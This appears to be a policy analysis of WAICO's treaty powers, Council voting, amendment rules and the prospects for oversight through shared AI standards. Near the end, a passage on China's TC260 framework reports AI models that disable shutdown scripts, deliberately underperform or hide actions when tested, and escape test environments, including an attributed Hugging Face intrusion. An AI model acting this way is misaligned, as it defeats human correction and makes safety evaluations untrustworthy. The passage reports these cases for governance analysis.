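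The same formula appears in a text of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic grouping that includes China and Russia. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a passage in which the members plan to strengthen coordination of development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Xi used nearly identical words in his Shanghai speech and said the result should be a "consensus-based global governance framework". Both texts describe coordination between governments, which supports reading Article 3 the same way.

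Magliveras suggests that WAICO might produce binding principles and guidelines on AI without a new treaty. Binding rules would go well beyond voluntary alignment, but WAICO would still need separate powers to review compliance or enforce them.

Article 3 also refers to interoperability, which can mean two things. The Russian account applies it to technical products, such as software from two countries that can exchange data. The Global Digital Compact applies it to governance, where it could mean that one country accepts another's safety tests, so a company does not have to repeat them. Accepting foreign tests requires trust in the testers, so governments might eventually want to check each other's testing centres. Under the reported functions, they would have to agree on those checks separately.

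### Sharing best practices

Sharing best practices could give WAICO some of the same information as monitoring. For example, a government might tell other members how it requires developers to report serious accidents and how many reports it receives. If members gave such presentations every year, WAICO would gradually learn how several countries supervise frontier AI.

However, the reported function does not oblige any member to take part or to describe its failures. WAICO might have to choose which practices to recommend, and so judge one country's policy to be better than another's. That judgement would not establish whether a country had met an obligation, and a country whose practice WAICO left out would face no formal consequence.

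Regular presentations could also create an expectation that every government will give one. *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), a notice on the Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz, presents the exchange of best practices as a benefit of joining, alongside capacity-building and a smaller technology gap. The notice is short and does not mention reporting to WAICO, but a new reporting duty would have been relevant because a document on the agreement was then open for public comment in Kazakhstan.

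### Results of the four-question test

The table applies the test to each function as the summaries describe it. "No" means that they report no such duty or power.

| Function | Must anyone supply information? | Can WAICO check it independently? | Does WAICO judge a named party? | Does anything follow? | Kind of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching supply and demand | No, users choose what to request or offer | No | No | No | Coordination and capacity-building |
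| Capacity-building | No | No | No | No | Capacity-building |
| Aligning strategies, rules and standards, and sharing best practices | No, members choose what to share | No | No | No | Coordination, possibly standard-setting |
| Scientific and open-source cooperation | No | No, beyond testing models that anyone can download | No | No | Coordination and capacity-building |
| Promoting global governance and convergence with the UN process | No | No | No | No | Coordination |
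| Cooperating with other organizations | No | No | No | No | Coordination |

The third row is the least certain because it covers several activities and WAICO has not yet shown how it will carry them out. If members agreed to send WAICO yearly reports on their AI rules and let it name those that failed to, the first and last answers would change.

### The limit to civilian AI

Magliveras notes that Article 2 does not restrict WAICO to civilian AI, but Article 3 expressly does. According to the notice on Zakon.kz, WAICO will likewise develop common approaches to AI "exclusively" for civilian purposes. Because Article 3 sets out WAICO's functions, its limit restricts what WAICO may do even where a purpose is worded more broadly.

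The limit excludes weapons that select their own targets and AI systems that help commanders plan attacks. WAICO could not use Article 3 to examine whether an army can stop such a system when it malfunctions, even though the malfunction might harm people outside the army. The UN General Assembly set a similar limit for its Panel and Dialogue, and has dealt with military AI in separate resolutions.

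General-purpose models are harder to classify, because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and to a defence ministry. The summaries do not define civilian AI. If the limit depends on use, WAICO could discuss the hospital's use of the model but not the ministry's. If any military use placed a model outside WAICO's functions, the limit would exclude many of the most capable models. The first reading seems more sensible, since the second would prevent WAICO from working on products that its members' companies and public services use every day.

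The Chair's Statement warns that frontier AI could threaten infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. WAICO could help members protect a civilian power grid against AI-assisted cyberattacks, even if the attacker might be a foreign army, but it could not examine the army's tools.

A civilian limit still allows for oversight. IAEA inspections, for example, exist to check whether use is civilian or military. WAICO has no reported right to make such checks, so a government could keep a model off the agenda by calling it military, or call a model civilian while its armed forces were using it.

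### What members must do

The clearest continuing duty in the summaries is the annual contribution each member makes to WAICO's budget under Article 9. The Council sets the amounts on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The union has ten classes and one more for its least developed members. The Council may also consider a country's level of economic development and ability to pay.

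WAICO does not learn how a member develops or regulates AI from the member's duty to pay contributions. Magliveras does not mention a penalty for late payment, though other organizations have one. For example, a UN member that owes two years of contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly. A similar rule in WAICO would enforce payment but would not affect members' AI policies.

Article 9 also allows companies and individuals to contribute money, with the Council's approval. An AI developer could help fund WAICO, and the summaries mention no requirement that it disclose anything about its models in return. Such funding would create a conflict of interest if WAICO began to judge developers' products.

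WAICO doesn't appear to screen states when they join, either. Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, such as having an AI law or a regulator, although the Council approves applications. Under Article 17, a member can leave with at least one year's written notice but remains responsible for existing obligations, such as unpaid contributions. Even treaties with strong oversight commonly allow states to leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets them withdraw with three months' notice.

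The summaries mention no duty to report on AI policy, give inspectors access or accept a review. They also mention no procedure for settling disputes between members and no suspension or expulsion for breaking the agreement.

### How firm the finding is

Magliveras does not discuss Articles 1, 4, 8, 11 to 14 or 16, or any article after 17. Founding treaties commonly use such articles for matters like the headquarters, legal status, immunities and amendments. They often include a disputes clause too, and the WAICO agreement may have one. Such a clause usually covers disagreements about what the treaty means. It could help members settle an argument over contributions, but it would not create a duty to disclose information about frontier AI.

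A reporting duty would change the finding more, and a summary could miss one if it covered only the early articles. In the constitution of the World Health Organization, for example, the objective and functions appear in the first two articles, but each member's duty to report annually on its progress in improving health is in Article 61.

Magliveras would probably have mentioned a similar duty to report if the WAICO agreement contained one, because it would have been relevant to his argument that AI needs global regulation. He would also be likely to notice a clause on sanctions, since he has written a book on how international organizations suspend and expel their members. But his commentary is brief and concentrates on structure and finance, so the omission is good but not conclusive evidence.

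Reading the published text can settle the matter. The first articles to check are those that Magliveras does not discuss, and the important words are those that oblige a member to "report", "provide" or "permit" something. A clause that only encourages members to exchange information would not change the test's result.

### Changes since the 2025 proposal

The three aims of 2025 (innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance) all appear in the final agreement. The platform and the scientific and open-source work correspond to innovation, and capacity-building to inclusive development. Coordinated governance became the function of aligning strategies, rules and standards, which matches the list Xi gave at the APEC meeting in November 2025.

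The agreement's clearest addition to those aims is that it limits WAICO to civilian AI. The agreement also makes convergence with the UN process and cooperation with other organizations separate functions. These additions define WAICO's field and its relations with other bodies but do not increase its authority over members.

WAICO's role in standards may have narrowed. When Li announced the proposal, Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the planned body as "setting inclusive standards on safety, ethics and interoperability". Article 3 refers to aligning and coordinating standards, which governments or other organizations may have written. China may have reduced its ambitions during the negotiations, or the magazine may have overstated them. Article 3 would still let members draft a common standard through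 WAICO if they agreed to.

The agreement includes the training, research partnerships and open-source sharing that Outlook Business mentioned. None of these three aims involved inspecting, reviewing or penalizing anyone, so the treaty does not seem to have dropped any oversight function from the proposal.

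## Whether the Council could add oversight powers later

The Council could probably ask members for information about frontier AI and create a body to study it, but it probably could not require them to answer without their further consent. In the published summaries of the founding agreement, the Council controls WAICO's internal organization but has no stated power to bind members in their AI policy. It could still develop a weaker form of oversight by publishing the names of states that ignored its requests, or by attaching conditions to optional programmes.

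### The Council and the Secretariat

Every member state evidently has a seat on the Council, since the quorum is a share of all members. The Council takes fair geographical spread into account when electing its chairperson. Magliveras notes that the agreement does not specify the chairperson's authority and expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so. Those rules could affect oversight, because a chairperson who controls the agenda could keep a proposal on frontier AI from reaching a vote.

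The summaries describe no authority for the Secretariat to open an inquiry or report a member's conduct on its own initiative. The IAEA's director general, by contrast, makes such reports when inspectors find non-compliance. The Secretariat could collect information from governments if the Council told it to.

Articles 5(3) and 6(1) also let the Council establish subsidiary bodies, and SESEC adds that it may set up working groups. Many treaties allow this. The 2010 cocoa agreement, for example, lets its Council create working groups "to assist it in carrying out its task", according to the text published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Such a group helps with the Council's existing work and doesn't gain new authority over governments, so if WAICO's Council can't inspect a developer, its working groups couldn't either.

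### How the Council takes decisions

At least two-thirds of the member states must attend a plenary session for the Council to decide anything. The members first seek consensus, which usually means that nobody present formally objects. If they cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt the decision under Article 7.

One state can therefore delay a decision but cannot veto it. Magliveras reports no special vote for China or any other founding member. He also doesn't report who decides that consensus has failed, which is another matter for the rules of procedure.

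The count also depends on whether each member has one vote. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024) compared voting rules in several treaties and found that each member state typically has one vote, with exceptions mainly for regional blocs that vote on behalf of their members. The summaries mention no weighted voting in WAICO, so equal votes are assumed in the figures below.

The other point is how to treat abstentions, which many treaties exclude from the count. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, "present and voting" covers only parties that vote for or against, according to a clause reproduced by the UN Environment Programme. WAICO's agreement may define the term the same way, or the Council may adopt that definition.

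### The voting arithmetic

The table shows figures for four membership sizes. The larger figures assume that every signatory ratifies, and the last row uses the November count of 38 that Xinhua reported.

| Member states | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |
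| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Fewer than half of the members can therefore pass a decision at a thinly attended session. With 38 members, 18 votes are 47 per cent. If abstentions don't count as votes, they can further lower the number of votes needed. If 26 of the 38 members attended and 11 abstained, ten of the remaining 15 votes would be enough.

Magliveras gives a lower figure for 29 members, writing that "any 13 members" could carry a decision. Under the rules he describes, 13 votes would be one too few if all 20 members of a minimum quorum voted, because 13 is only 65 per cent of 20. He may have rounded the quorum down to 19, which is just below two-thirds of 29. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained and abstentions did not count.

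He also warns that a single vote could be enough to pass a decision in an organization of three members. The quorum would be two, but one vote out of two is only half, so a single vote would succeed only if the other member present abstained and its abstention did not count as a vote. A member that abstained would probably not have blocked consensus either, so the Council could have made the same decision without a vote.

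States that oppose a new oversight measure can block it by voting against it or by staying away. If all 38 members vote, 13 votes against are enough. If only the quorum of 26 votes, nine are enough. If 13 members stay away, the Council is one short of its quorum.

The voting rule may matter less than it appears to from the table. The World Trade Organization also allows votes when consensus fails, but its members have almost always preferred to keep negotiating. If WAICO's members did the same, a few determined governments could delay a reporting scheme for years. Although China has only one vote, it would be well placed to do this because it hosts the organization and has the most significant AI industry of any member.

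### Starting with three members

Article 15 lets WAICO start after only three ratifications, so a handful of states could make its first decisions. Magliveras fears that a Council of three would be little more than a bilateral arrangement, since two members could hold a valid session.

The early members could adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions before most signatories had a vote. States that ratified later would need a two-thirds majority to change them by vote. Rambler, a Russian news site, quotes Russia's foreign ministry as saying that it will help improve WAICO's working mechanisms "to take into account the interests and priorities of all its members". The remark suggests that Russia considers those mechanisms unfinished.

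The first members are unlikely to use this opportunity to create strong oversight. They need other signatories to ratify, and a demanding reporting scheme might deter those states. Such a scheme would also cover very few countries. A Council of three could more easily adopt rules that allow for later oversight, for instance by letting working groups request information from members.

A small Council would not guarantee China control, either. If three members all voted, the other two could outvote it.

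### Funding and withdrawal

The Council could use money to gain some influence over members without a new treaty. Article 9 lets WAICO accept donations from companies and individuals, as well as money from international organizations and governments. Magliveras presumes these governments are those of non-members. WAICO may also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which he takes to mean that it may sell services to states or other organizations.

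A paid or optional service could include verification. For example, a government without its own testing centre might hire WAICO to test a model before buying it for its hospitals. The contract could require the developer to hand over test records and let WAICO repeat the tests. These checks would apply only to developers that wanted the sale.

The Universal Postal Union, whose contribution classes WAICO will use, divides its finances in a similar way. Its members pay into a regular budget and separately fund bodies called cooperatives in exchange for their services. If WAICO copied this arrangement, some members could pay for a joint testing programme and accept its conditions while the rest stayed out. The Council would need to approve the programme but would not have to impose a duty on any member.

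Outside donors could push WAICO toward or away from oversight. A foundation might pay for research on loss of control, or a developer might offer money on the understanding that WAICO stayed away from its models. The Council would have to judge whether such a gift distorted WAICO's purposes.

A member that dislikes a new measure can also leave, but Article 17 requires a year's notice. If the Council had validly required yearly reports, a state that gave notice the next day might still owe one, though it could probably submit a thin report, or none, with few consequences. A threat to leave would matter more before the Council voted, especially if it came from a large contributor.

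### Amending the agreement

Amending the agreement would be the clearest way to add an oversight power. Members could insert an article that required reports on frontier AI, allowed inspections or set penalties. The published summaries don't describe an amendment clause, so it is unknown what majority an amendment would need or how it would affect states that voted against it. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CCTV, lists the agreement's contents, including its purposes, functions, decision-making procedures and membership rules, but does not mention amendments.

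Founding treaties differ on whether an amendment can bind a state that opposes it. Under the IAEA's Statute, an amendment binds every member once two-thirds of the General Conference have approved it and two-thirds of all members have accepted it. Under the constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization, another UN agency, an amendment that creates new obligations binds only the members that accept it, and only after two-thirds have done so.

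If 26 of WAICO's 38 members accepted a reporting duty, the IAEA's rule would impose it on the other 12 as well. Under the Food and Agriculture Organization's rule, only the 26 would have to report, even if the most capable developers were in the other 12 countries.

If the agreement has no amendment clause, the default rules for treaties between states in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply. They let the parties amend a treaty by agreement, but an amendment does not bind an existing party that refuses to join it. A state that joins the treaty after it has been amended is presumed to accept the amended version unless it expresses a different intention. Signatories that are slow to ratify therefore have a reason to watch for amendments by the first members.

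### Powers that a treaty does not state

An organization can also have implied powers, which its treaty does not mention but which it needs to perform its functions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as having independent status, which suggests that it can hold legal rights separately from its members, for instance by signing contracts. That status does not establish which powers members have given it.

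The leading case is *Reparation for Injuries* (1949), an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In 1948, an extremist group killed Folke Bernadotte, a UN mediator, in Jerusalem. The UN Charter did not mention a right to claim compensation for such a death, so the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could bring a claim against the responsible government.

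The Court found that it could. It held that the UN has powers that arise "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The Court reasoned that the UN sends people on dangerous missions, and that they cannot work independently if they have to rely on their own governments for protection.

All 15 judges accepted that the UN could claim for its own losses, but four rejected a claim on behalf of the victim. One of the four, Green Hackworth, argued that implied powers must follow from powers that the treaty expressly grants. On his narrower view, WAICO's members could not derive a reporting duty from the broad aim of making AI safe. They would have to show that a function expressly given to WAICO could not work without that duty.

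The Court set a clearer limit in 1996. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court voted 11 to three not to answer, because the question fell outside the WHO's activities. Unlike a state, an international organization can act only in the field its members have assigned to it.

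The Court accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and help countries prepare for them. But those effects are the same whether or not an attack is legal, so the WHO did not need a ruling on legality to do its work. The Court also noted that questions about the use of force and arms control belonged to other parts of the UN system.

The WHO opinion makes it harder for WAICO to claim broad implied oversight powers. WAICO's members could argue that they cannot address AI risks collectively, as Article 2 intends, if governments hide information about dangerous models. That is a good reason to share information, but it doesn't show that reporting must be compulsory. Members can coordinate their rules, train officials and share best practices using information that governments volunteer. Mandatory reporting would improve some of this work, but under the Court's 1949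 test, an implied power must be essential.

A government that opposed a WAICO reporting scheme could also cite the division of responsibilities between WAICO and the UN. WAICO's functions include convergence with the UN process on AI, and the UN has given scientific assessment to its own Panel, so the government could argue that members meant to support the UN's work instead of building a parallel system. This argument is weaker than in the WHO's case because WAICO is not part of the UN.

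It is unclear who would settle such a dispute. The UN's main organs can request advisory opinions from the Court, and the General Assembly has authorized other UN bodies to do so. WAICO, as an independent organization, has no such right. In a 1962 opinion on the cost of peacekeeping, the Court presumed that the UN acts within its powers when its action is suited to one of its stated purposes. If lawyers applied the same presumption to WAICO, a member that considered a Council decision unlawful would have to make the case against it.

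### Powers that grew through practice

An organization can gain authority without a change to its treaty. In 1947 the UN Commission on Human Rights accepted that it had no power to act on complaints about violations. Twenty years later, its parent body authorized it to examine information about gross violations. Governments had not amended the UN Charter to make this possible, but the membership had changed, and many newly independent states wanted the UN to act against apartheid in South Africa.

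ICAO's Assembly added safety audits by resolution, which is closer to what WAICO might attempt. The Chicago Convention has no article on audits, but it already gave governments obligations that auditors could check. ICAO also signed a memorandum with each state on how it would conduct the audit. WAICO has no reported equivalent of those obligations.

Under the Vienna Convention, lawyers interpreting a treaty also take account of later conduct that shows the parties agree on what it means. If every WAICO member sent a yearly report for a decade and treated reporting as a duty, a state that stopped might find it hard to claim that the treaty had never required it. If some members reported and others openly refused, their conduct would not show such agreement.

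### A request for reports on training runs

To see where these limits might fall, suppose that WAICO has 38 members and the Council creates a working group on frontier AI. It asks each government for a yearly report on large training runs, the computing jobs in which developers build new models. The report would cover every run above 10^25 computing operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. For each run, governments would name the developer, estimate the computing power and describe the safety tests.

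The Council probably has the power to ask members for information. It can create working groups, and its functions include coordinating governance rules and sharing best practices. Each member would be free to refuse, so the request doesn't need a strong legal basis. If the Council couldn't reach consensus, 18 votes could be enough to send the request.

A member could object that a list of companies' training runs is not a best practice or a governance rule. The Council could answer by asking how each government supervises such runs and using the cases as evidence. The restriction to civilian AI is harder to deal with, because a developer often trains a general-purpose model before anyone knows who will use it. The Council might have to exclude runs that a defence ministry commissioned and let governments decide which runs those are.

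Even if the Council added oversight powers, members probably wouldn't have to comply with its requests. An organization's decisions often bind members on internal matters, such as the budget, but not on policy. The UN General Assembly, for example, sets each member's share of the UN's costs but can usually only recommend what governments should do. The UN's founders wanted the Security Council's decisions to bind members, so they wrote that duty into the Charter. The summaries of WAICO's agreement mention no similar clause, and the right to take decisions by a two-thirds vote does not settle which decisions are binding.

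A government might still have a modest duty to take the request seriously. Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued in 1955 that a state may reject a UN recommendation but must first consider it in good faith. He was writing about a territory under international supervision, so the argument is weaker for an ordinary member of WAICO. Even if the duty applied, a government could meet it by explaining why it would not report.

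The government would also have to know the answer. If its law did not require developers to disclose their training runs, they could refuse to tell it. A new national law could require disclosure, but the Council has no reported power to make a member pass one.

There is no reported penalty for a state that refuses a voluntary request. Under the general law of treaties, the other parties can suspend a treaty's operation in response to a serious breach, but refusing a voluntary request is not a breach.

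The Council could still respond within its own programmes. It might publish a list of the governments that had replied, or offer places in a course on model testing only to countries that reported. It could reasonably argue that an organization may publish its own records and set conditions for its own training. A member could object that such conditions turn a request into an obligation and conflict with the aim of making AI available to all. Whether they amounted to an obligation would depend largely on how valuable the benefit was. Few states would feel forced to report to keep a place in a short course, but they could find it much harder to give up access to scarce computing power.

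The Council would be monitoring states if it named those that refused to report, or if it withheld benefits from them. This is the most plausible way for it to gain an oversight power without amending the treaty. The power would be weak because the Council could not check the reports.

Adding oversight powers would also be politically difficult. CCTV reported at the time of the signing that joining WAICO would not place "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on members' AI development. The report cited only unnamed sources, and the word "unnecessary" leaves room for some limits. But a government that joined on this understanding would have good reason to complain if the Council began to penalize members for staying silent.

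### Binding principles without a new treaty

Magliveras discusses "hard law", meaning principles that legally bind states, as something that might happen if WAICO succeeded as a rule-maker. He does not identify an article that gives the Council the power to make such rules.

Some international organizations can make binding rules without negotiating a new treaty each time, because states accepted that power when they joined. The WHO's Health Assembly can adopt regulations on matters such as the spread of disease. These regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation within a set period. ICAO's Council adopts aviation standards by a two-thirds vote, though states may give notice that their own practices differ. In both cases, the founding treaty expressly provides for the procedure.

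The reported text of WAICO's agreement offers much less support for a power to bind members. Aligning governance rules is one of WAICO's functions, and a binding rule might align them faster than a recommendation. But governments can also align their laws voluntarily, so the power is hard to describe as essential. If states had meant to let as few as 18 of 38 members make AI law for the rest, they would probably have said so clearly and given the others a way to opt out.

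The members could agree among themselves to be bound by a set of principles. For example, each government might sign a declaration accepting a legal duty to test frontier models before release. Under the Vienna Convention, however, a written agreement between states that is governed by international law is a treaty, whatever the states call it. The declaration might avoid a long negotiation, but each state would still have to consent to it.

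Magliveras's argument is stronger if the rules apply only to WAICO's own work. The Council could probably require the Secretariat to protect confidential test results, or require suppliers on the matching platform to disclose known safety problems. A supplier that broke such a rule could lose its place on the platform. This would be a small enforcement power, and a company could escape it by selling elsewhere.

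## Whether shared standards could work as indirect oversight

Governments, public buyers and laboratories could use standards that WAICO endorsed to check AI developers. WAICO's role would end with its endorsement, unless members also asked it to certify models or approve laboratories. Aligning technical standards is already one of its functions. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said in 2025 that the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business.

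### How a voluntary standard becomes a requirement

A WAICO standard, like an ITU Recommendation, would be voluntary until a government adopted it. An endorsement from a respected body makes adoption easier, since officials can rely on work that other experts have reviewed. A government can then write the standard into law or its public contracts, after which a developer that ignores it breaks the law or loses the contract.

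Somebody also has to check whether products meet the standard, through testing or certification known as conformity assessment. A developer may test its own product and sign a declaration, or the buyer may insist on an independent laboratory. National accreditation bodies normally check that such laboratories have competent staff and reliable methods.

The European Union's AI Act gives standards a softer legal role. If a high-risk AI system follows a European standard that the European Commission has formally accepted, the law presumes it meets the matching legal requirements. A company may use another method but must then show that it works. Most companies will probably follow the standard because that is cheaper.

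### A test for dangerous capabilities

Suppose WAICO has 38 members and one of its working groups writes a test of whether an AI model can break into computer systems. The test contains 200 simulated networks, and a model passes if it breaks into no more than ten of them with its safeguards switched on. The Council endorses the test and recommends it to members.

One member buys AI models for its hospitals and tax offices and decides to require a pass certificate for every such contract. Its accreditation body approves a university laboratory to run the test. A developer that wants the hospital contract gives the laboratory access to its model, which fails because it breaks into 14 networks during the test. The developer trains the model to refuse more requests to break into networks, and on the second attempt it breaks into six and passes. The health ministry signs a contract that requires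 a new test after each major update and lets the ministry cancel if the model fails.

| Step | Who acts | Kind of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing the test | WAICO's Council | Standard-setting |
| Requiring a certificate for public contracts | The member's government | National rule-making |
| Approving the laboratory | The national accreditation body | Compliance review of the laboratory |
| Testing the model and reporting the result | The laboratory | Verification and compliance review of the model |
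| Refusing or cancelling the contract | The health ministry | Enforcement |

The developer has faced oversight, but none of it came from WAICO, which received no information, checked nothing, made no judgment and imposed no consequences. WAICO would not know that the model had failed the first time unless the ministry told it.

The developer could also avoid the test by giving up the contract, which a large company might do if the country were small. Losing public-sector contracts in 38 countries would cost much more, but some governments might waive the test for a cheap or politically favoured supplier.

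Models that anyone can download create another gap. If a local software company built the hospital's system on such a model, the contract would bind that company, and the original developer might never deal with the laboratory. Anyone else who downloaded the model could remove the safeguards that helped it pass.

### What the WTO rules add

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade can give a voluntary international standard legal weight. The agreement aims to stop governments from using product rules to block imports without good reason. A WTO member that regulates a product must base its rule on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim such as safety. A safety rule that follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The agreement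 has similar provisions on testing and certification.

A dispute over tinned fish shows how this can work. European law allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". Peru, which exported a different species, relied on a voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN food standards body. That standard allowed other species to use the name with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the European rule should have been based on the standard.

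If a WAICO test had the same status, China could argue that American or European rules on dangerous capabilities should follow it, even though neither the United States nor the EU belongs to WAICO. The United States or the EU could reply that the test was too weak to protect the public, and China would then have to prove that it was strong enough.

The agreement would not cover the hospital contract, however. It excludes specifications that governments set for their own purchases, which fall under a separate procurement agreement that binds only the WTO members that join it. It also excludes services, which probably include models that customers use over the internet. The WTO's services agreement gives international standards a weaker role. The rules on technical barriers would matter most if a government regulated AI inside products such as cars or medical devices.

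### Whether a WAICO standard would qualify

The agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. It does not list approved standards bodies. In 2012 the Appellate Body applied the definition to a dolphin conservation agreement whose tuna labelling rules Mexico wanted to use against the United States. It found that the conservation agreement was not open enough, because new countries could join only if existing parties invited them by consensus.

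WAICO has a better claim because its agreement opens membership to all states, though the Council still approves applications. If the Council routinely approved them, WAICO would probably count as open. Rejecting a government for political reasons would weaken its claim. The EU and Hong Kong are WTO members but not states, so they may be unable to join WAICO. ITU also limits full membership to states, yet governments widely treat its standards as international, so this restriction matters less than it might seem.

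Under the 2012 ruling, WAICO would also need recognized activities in standardization, but it has no known standards. Under a 2000 WTO committee decision, international standards should come from a transparent and impartial process that seeks consensus. A test that passed with 18 votes over strong objections would not fit that description well, although the Appellate Body held in the sardines case that a standard does not need consensus to qualify.

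A WAICO standard would therefore probably not qualify today, but it could later. WAICO's members could get there sooner by taking their text to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which already has a joint committee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission. An ISO standard based on WAICO's draft would have a much stronger claim under the WTO rules because of ISO's procedures. Even then, a government might struggle to enforce it. Since 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear new appeals, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing.

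### The framework China could bring

The most likely Chinese starting point for shared standards is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 developed the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and released it on 14 September 2026, following versions in 2024 and 2025.

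TC260 names WAICO in one of the framework's five principles, describing it as an authoritative and open platform and calling for the same alignment of strategies, rules and standards as Article 3 of WAICO's agreement. This shows that Chinese standards officials see WAICO as a place to promote their approach, but TC260 does not propose that WAICO adopt the framework or check whether anyone follows it.

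The framework has become more specific about loss of control with each version. In 2024 its drafters wrote that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control.

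In version 3.0, TC260 describes behaviour that the industry has already reported. Some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models have also broken out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last description resembles the July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which The Standard attributes to escaped OpenAI agents.

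Under the hospital contract, a model that can recognize a test might hide its ability to break into networks, and the laboratory would then certify a dangerous model as safe. TC260 itself warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable.

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 describes early signs that AI is speeding up its own improvement and warns that the technology could develop faster than people can predict or control, or in a direction they did not choose. In the principles, it calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks and repeats Xi's call for monitoring and emergency response systems. In these passages, TC260 sets no capability threshold at which a developer would have to stop training a model.

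The sections on AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, would be easier to turn into a standard. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, an appendix requires each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. It also requires a person to approve high-risk actions and operators to withdraw an agent's credentials when they retire it. A laboratory could check each of these requirements.

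Other parts are more political. TC260 lists the use of export controls to block AI supply chains as a safety risk, and its rules for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides, as OhmyNews points out. A WAICO member could adopt only the provisions on agents.

### Whether the framework is binding

Version 3.0 is not binding. TC260 says it aims to build consensus on how to prevent and manage AI risks, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the document sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, also concluded that version 2.0 was not binding, but added that it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*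 describes the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without issuing new binding law.

TC260's documents have gained force this way before. In 2024 the committee published a technical document setting out security requirements for chatbots and similar services. Chinese rules already required many providers to pass a security assessment before launching such a service, and the document became the practical guide to passing it. A version became a recommended national standard in 2025. China's first national standards on AI security dealt more with current harms than with frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

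Standards on newer risks may follow. TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 200 organizations in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents, The Standard reported. If China adopts it, Chinese authorities will enforce it on developers in China. It would bind developers in another WAICO member only if that country's government also adopted it.

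### Two accounts of how norms spread

Chinese approaches could also spread without formal adoption. Two contributors to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Slovak Asia research institute CEIAS, expect this to happen in different ways.

Michael Caster, who works on China at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, thinks institutions gain influence by training officials, setting standards, coordinating research and building networks, which gradually shape what people accept as international best practice. On his account, WAICO can have influence without replacing existing forums, because its members can get used to China's approach within it and then promote that approach in more important bodies. This worries him because he believes China's approach favours state control of information over human rights, and he wants European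 governments to watch which countries follow Serbia into WAICO. He also concedes that China's leadership in AI governance is still more an aspiration than a fact.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO is mainly a body for setting norms. She sees it as a container for China's existing cooperation with individual countries. She argues that norms may spread more through infrastructure and AI models than through documents. Chinese open models are cheap and permissively licensed, so a government that builds its services on them might gradually accept the safety practices that come with them.

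Both accounts could be true, since a ministry could send staff to a WAICO course and also run its services on a Chinese model. But if Caster is right, WAICO's meetings and courses are a major source of influence, whereas if Blablová is right, the model's price and quality matter more, and Chinese practices could spread just as quickly in countries that never join.

One weakness in Blablová's account is that a developer's safety choices do not last long in an open model. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, notes that anyone can download and adapt such a model. A government could therefore apply its own safety rules to a Chinese model. Relying on a Chinese company for cloud computing, updates and technical support would probably influence a government more than using the model alone.

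Blablová also argues that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing. Studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

### Evidence that would decide between them

SESEC treats it as an open question whether WAICO will allow genuine pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. The organization is too young to have had either effect.

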